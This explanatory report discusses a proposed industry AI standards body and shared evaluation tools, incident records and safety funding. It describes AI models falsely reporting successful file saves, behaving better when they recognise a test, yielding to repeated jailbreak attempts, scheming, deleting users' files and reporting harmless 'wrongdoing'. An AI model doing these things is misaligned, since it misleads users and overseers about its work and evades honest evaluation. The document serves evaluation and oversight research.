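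Membership was also unsettled. The working group did not expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, though it might assess them later if their models reached the threshold. Leaving them out makes a launch easier, but it also lets a company that builds a dangerous model stay outside if it dislikes the standards.

| Claim | Evidence in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hassabis proposed a standards body | Confirmed in his published essay |
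| OpenAI is working on one with Anthropic and Google | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| The name, functions, possible leaders and lack of government oversight | Anonymous sources |
| The White House asked the companies to agree first | Anonymous sources |
| A launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027 | A hope reported by anonymous sources |
| SAFA has opened | Nobody has announced this |

### The model from Wall Street

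Hassabis and the three companies took their model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation and settles disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

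FINRA has compulsory membership and government oversight, both of which SAFA would lack. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join, so a firm that dislikes the rules cannot leave and keep trading. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

Oversight also affects how antitrust law treats a self-regulator. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange had broken the Sherman Act by ordering its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Dallas broker without telling him why or giving him a hearing. No agency had the power to review the exchange's order. In later cases, where the SEC did supervise the conduct, the court found that securities law applied instead of antitrust law. A standards body that excluded an AI company without notice, reasons or outside review would therefore be taking a serious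 legal risk, as well as acting unfairly.

FINRA has a mixed record even though a regulator oversees it. Critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accuse it of favouring the firms that fund it. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, said that some large brokerages found an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding fault, but it worked from public records.

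### Would an industry body raise standards?

The best argument for SAFA is speed. When Lehane spoke in September, Congress was unlikely to pass an AI law before the end of the year, but an industry body can be set up without a vote. It can pay salaries that attract people who understand the newest models, buy enough computing power to test them, and change a test within weeks. American nuclear companies set up their own industry body within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, but they already had a federal regulator, and a serious accident at any plant threatened them all.

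A common standard could also spread beyond its founders. If hospitals and banks refused to buy untested models, a developer outside SAFA would have a commercial reason to submit its own for testing. Foreign governments might adopt the results, the way many drug regulators in practice rely on American decisions. Kahn pointed out that no sales standard can stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own military and never selling it.

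The main objection is that the leading companies would write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, so he has an interest too, but the cost of testing alone could favor large companies. If testing a model costs $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.01% of it, while one with $50 million pays 10%. Hassabis would exempt weaker models, which would protect most small companies, but any that built a model good enough to compete would have to pay for testing.

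SAFA could also weaken the case for a law. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such bodies solve much, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public worry. OpenAI can answer that it also supports legislation. Lehane said it would back bipartisan proposals on catastrophic risk, "whatever we can get through". But a company that sincerely wants a law can still benefit while lawmakers wait to see how the voluntary scheme works.

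The founders could answer most of these objections in SAFA's charter.

| Objection | Design feature |
|---|---|
| Members pay the people who judge them | A fee fixed several years ahead, so that nobody can punish a bad verdict by cutting the budget |
| The largest companies control the rules | A majority of independent board members, whom the companies cannot dismiss, and seats for smaller and open-source developers |
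| Tests keep competitors out | A threshold based on dangerous abilities, fees that rise with revenue, published reasons and an appeal to someone outside SAFA |
| Companies ignore an unwelcome verdict | Publication of every result, including failures and refusals to take part, and fines that rise with revenue |
| A voluntary scheme delays a law | A fixed date on which SAFA gives its tests and records to a public agency or closes |
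| Meetings become a cover for collusion | A government observer, published minutes and a ban on discussing prices, customers and launch dates |

Some of these features are easier for the founders to adopt than others. On the day SAFA opens, they could promise to publish every result, but they cannot create a right of appeal to a public agency unless the government agrees. Without that right, an excluded company would have to go to court.

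A private body also should not decide on a slowdown. If three market leaders agree through SAFA to postpone their next models, smaller rivals may gain time to catch up, but customers cannot tell whether the danger was real or the leaders wanted a break from competing. SAFA could instead publish in advance which test results would justify a pause, run the tests, and report the results to a public agency with the legal power to order a pause. The order would bind Meta and every other developer in the country, including those that had never joined SAFA.

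## Building and maintaining shared safety tools

Standards bodies, government institutes and rival companies can all test AI models, and their results are easier to believe if other people can repeat them. When a company only promises that its model is honest, outsiders have to judge the company. Publishing the test as well lets them run it themselves, look for mistakes in the code and try the same questions on other models. They still have to trust whoever chose what to measure, but people who distrust one another can at least argue about the same result.

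| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who runs it | Steward and version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect (evaluation software) | A model, a set of tasks and a scoring rule | Scores and a record of every run | Anyone | UK AI Security Institute; 0.3.271, September 2026 |
| Petri (automated auditing) | A description of a situation to explore | Conversations, scores and summaries | Developers, institutes and researchers | Meridian Labs; 3.0, May 2026 |
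| AILuminate (benchmark) | A chatbot's answers to hazardous prompts | A safety grade | MLCommons for official grades; anyone for practice | MLCommons; 1.1 |
| AI Incident Database (record of harms) | Public reports, mostly news articles | Numbered incidents with linked reports | Volunteers and human editors | Responsible AI Collaborative; no fixed version, and up to Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026 |

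### One test in two laboratories

Inspect is free software for testing language models. The UK AI Security Institute made it available to everyone in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own tests of frontier models, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. A researcher supplies a dataset of tasks, a solver (the steps the model goes through, including the prompt), any tools the model may use, and a scorer that judges the answers. The institute also offers more than 200 ready-made tests, and the companion library *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) has a registry where researchers can add their own.

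In this invented example, Laboratory A wants to know whether an office assistant admits that something went wrong.

1. **Define the failure.** The assistant fails if its final report states or implies that it saved a file when the save did not work. A short guide covers borderline cases.
2. **Write the tasks.** The laboratory writes 200 office tasks with a simulated file-saving tool that always returns an error.
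3. **Check the grader.** A language model judges each report, and two people read 100 of them to see whether they agree with it.
4. **Run the test.** Models X and Y each do every task once.
5. **Publish everything needed to repeat it.** This includes the tasks, the code, the records and the exact versions of Inspect, the grader and both models.

Laboratory B then repeats the test with some changes.

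| Run | False reports from X | False reports from Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 24 of 200 (12%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | X |
| Laboratory B, newer grader | 50 of 200 (25%) | 41 of 200 (20.5%) | Y |
| Laboratory B, original grader | 27 of 200 (13.5%) | 37 of 200 (18.5%) | X |
| Laboratory B, one sentence added to the prompt | 20 of 200 (10%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | Y |
| Laboratory A, first 50 tasks only | 6 of 50 (12%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | Too close to call |

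Laboratory B first used a newer version of the grader, which reversed the models' ranking. Inspect had recorded every run, so the researchers could check each verdict. The new grader had missed three of X's 27 false reports and four of Y's 37. It had also wrongly flagged 26 of X's honest reports, which were long and cautious, but only eight of Y's. OpenAI's grader made a similar mistake in 2025, when it marked Claude's polite refusals as failures.

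The added sentence was "Tell the user about any step that failed." X improved slightly, but Y improved so much that it overtook X. Both results are valid. The result with the sentence is more relevant to a business that writes careful instructions for its assistant, while the original is more relevant to someone who uses the assistant without adding instructions.

With 200 tasks, Laboratory A's gap of 8 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. With 50 tasks, the margin would be about 14 points, and the laboratory couldn't tell from the same percentages which model is better. Laboratory B's gap of 5 points would also be inconclusive alone. Pooling the two laboratories' results gives 400 runs of each model and a gap of 6.5 points with a margin of about 5, which still favours X. But both laboratories used the same 200 tasks, and X might do worse on others. Laboratory B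 could test this by writing a new set of tasks from the same definition.

### Petri and automated audits

A fixed set of tasks can reveal only the faults its author thought of. Petri, a tool that Anthropic built on Inspect and released in October 2025, searches more widely. A researcher describes a situation in plain language, such as the model working for a company that is hiding a safety problem. An AI agent called the auditor then holds a long conversation with the model under test, playing the users and simulating the tools, and another model scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic says that testing an idea takes only minutes of hands-on work.

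Somebody still has to read the conversations, because a high score for whistleblowing doesn't show whether the model misjudged the situation. In the first trial, on 14 models, some tried to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

A model may also behave better than usual because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced changes to make its test conversations more realistic and added 70 scenarios. Version 3.0 has an add-on, Dish, that can use the instructions and surrounding software from a model's real deployment. This helps developers more than outsiders, who often can't get access to either.

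The auditor model improvises, so a second laboratory will never get exactly the same conversations. To check the first laboratory's results, it has to run many conversations with the same auditor and scoring models and compare how often the tested model misbehaves. If the auditor is a commercial model and its developer retires it, nobody can repeat the audit this way. An auditor with downloadable weights avoids this problem, but it may be less skilled at finding faults.

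*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute used an early version to test Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's model and OpenAI's GPT-5 did best in the first trial, and an outsider could reasonably ask whether Anthropic chose scenarios that suited Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Meridian has no model to promote, but it inherited Anthropic's scenarios and scoring. Competitors could test for bias by adding their own scenarios and checking whether the models' ranking changes.

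### AILuminate and leaked tests

A hospital choosing a chatbot needs something like a food hygiene rating, because it won't read thousands of conversations. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, sends chatbots hazardous prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and unsafe medical advice. Its grader, which MLCommons made by combining several openly available safety models, counts the unsafe answers. MLCommons then gives the chatbot one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

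Most of the grades compare a chatbot with reference models. A chatbot is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference. If the reference fails on 2% of prompts, a chatbot that fails on 2.8% is "Good" and one that fails on 3.2% is "Fair". A "Good" chatbot that receives a million such prompts could still give 28,000 unsafe answers. If MLCommons replaced the reference with safer models, a chatbot's grade could fall even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

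MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* states that the benchmark covers only one prompt and one answer at a time. It therefore can't detect a chatbot that refuses a request at first but gives in after repeated attempts. It also leaves out bias, which may appear only over many exchanges. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts included attempts to get around its safeguards. A buyer should therefore ask for both results. MLCommons has since developed a separate jailbreak benchmark and is working on one for agents.

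Any public test can leak into training data, because developers collect text from across the internet. MLCommons publishes a set of practice prompts and keeps the official ones secret. Comparing a chatbot's results on the two sets can expose a leak. If it gives unsafe answers to 1% of the practice prompts but 4% of equally difficult secret ones, it has probably learned the practice set.

Some test authors put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them before training. This works only if developers look for the string, and it doesn't catch questions copied without it. Writing new questions regularly is more reliable but costs more. Keeping the official prompts secret also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check them for mistakes. MLCommons got some outside scrutiny when members of its working group and the UL Research Institutes,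 a safety science organisation, developed a way to rate the reliability of benchmarks.

### The AI Incident Database

The computer scientist Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that aviation had become safer partly by studying its accidents, while AI companies had no common record and kept repeating one another's mistakes. Anyone can submit a report of harm or near harm involving an AI system. Editors decide whether it qualifies and group reports of the same event under one numbered incident. According to McGregor, the OECD's common framework for reporting incidents built partly on this work.

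The database is useful for finding out what has gone wrong, but poor for measuring how often. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Their interests influence what appears. Between May and July the editors added 148 incidents, 25 of them about political influence. Judging by their titles, 14 of those 25 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that an editor had noticed reports about an election there and searched older local news. The search preserved cases that the international press had missed, but it doesn't mean that Kosovo has more AI disinformation than its neighbours.

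Duplicates also distort the count. The OECD's monitor uses software to group news articles over four days, so an article published a month after the event can appear as a separate incident. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), researchers had 895 reports of scheming by AI systems, many of them about the same events. They grouped reports with similar wording, then merged groups that had sufficiently similar text and involved the same product and kind of action within 60 days. They also checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. They acknowledge that this can still miss duplicates or merge separate events. For example, if Claude deleted one person's files and then another's in the same month, the software might count the two events as one.

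The AI Incident Database relies on people to make these decisions, which becomes harder as reports multiply. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes helping editors with software that finds earlier incidents resembling a new report. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses "variants", separate events in which the same system causes similar harm in the same way. Recording variants under the original incident avoids hundreds of nearly identical entries while still showing that the harm happened more than once.

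Even a clean count doesn't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because people are also using it more. If harmful conversations double while all conversations triple, the rate of harm falls by a third. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and use separately. They searched the database for cases of chatbots encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But their estimate of the number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all of them from a few reports that each covered many conversations.

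The companies with the best information rarely contribute. McGregor says this is because a frank internal account of how a product hurt someone could help that person sue. He advises companies to collect incidents privately and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. That may make products safer, but competitors would learn nothing from it. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing software flaws and face less political resistance there.

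### Paying for research and upkeep

The AI Safety Fund started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, three charitable foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. It made its first grants in April 2024, to researchers it had approached. In late 2024 it asked for proposals, received more than 100 and chose 11 recipients, who got over $5 million in total. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* appeared in December 2025, about a year after the call. Researchers may have started work before the announcement, but a year is a long wait for money to study models that change every few months.

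The Meridian Institute, an independent administrator (and a different organisation from Meridian Labs), originally ran the fund. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, took over. This kept the fund going but brought it closer to the companies whose models the researchers study. The fund had limited its early grants to work on models already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Such a rule excludes the unreleased models that worried employees in November 2026.

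Some of the fund's results are tools that others can use. With its support, the non-profit SecureBio built a virology test of 322 questions, many with original photographs. Anthropic later used the test to evaluate Mythos 5.1. Another recipient wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on dangerous bacteria. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported that these prompts were awaiting a review for information hazards before publication.

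The Alignment Project is larger and is run by a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the institute had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed, as did Canadian and Australian public bodies and several charities and investors. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose among more than 800 applications. Staff assessed every application and shortlisted 101, then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

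The Project's results are only beginning to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), published in September, credits the Project and the funder Coefficient Giving. In February the UK AI Security Institute said applications for the next round would open in the summer, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though the institute still plans other academic grants. The change showed researchers who had prepared for the summer round the risk of depending on one funder, even one with many contributors.

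Both funds mainly pay for new research. Maintenance is harder to finance because it doesn't produce publishable papers. In November 2025, users downloaded the equivalent of nearly 80,000 full copies of the AI Incident Database, and by December the traffic had outgrown its free hosting, according to *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026). McGregor is looking for sponsors among companies that sell AI risk and compliance services, which would get early access to the data and direct influence on the database's development. Such companies gain when AI looks risky, so the editors should keep sponsors out of decisions about individual incidents and publish what each sponsor pays.

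### Decisions for a maintainer

| Choice | The trade-off | A workable compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Open or restricted tests | Anyone can check an open test, but developers can train on it | Publish the method and practice questions, and let an outside reviewer see the rest |
| Company or independent control | A company has money and knows its models, but benefits from good results | Let the company build the tool and hand it over with several years' funding |
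| Fixed or changing versions | A fixed test allows comparison over time but becomes too easy | Number every version and run some older models on both the old and the new one |
| Who corrects errors | Users find many mistakes, but some have a stake in the answer | Let anyone report an error, name the person who decides, and publish each correction |

Changing versions makes results harder to compare, even when the maintainer is careful. New software reversed the order of two Claude models on the virology test, and readers could tell that the software was the cause only because Anthropic had run both models on both versions.

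Free software can also disappear or decay when its owner loses interest. Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. The site had linked AI papers to their code and ranked models on thousands of benchmarks, and researchers had relied on it for years. Its data was openly licensed, so others could keep copies, but copies soon go out of date if nobody updates them.

Inspect depends heavily on one government institute, whose budget and priorities can change. If the institute stopped maintaining Inspect, the MIT licence listed with *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) would let others continue the work, but they would need engineers who understand the code. The institute could reduce this risk now by giving people at a second organisation authority to approve changes and publish new versions.
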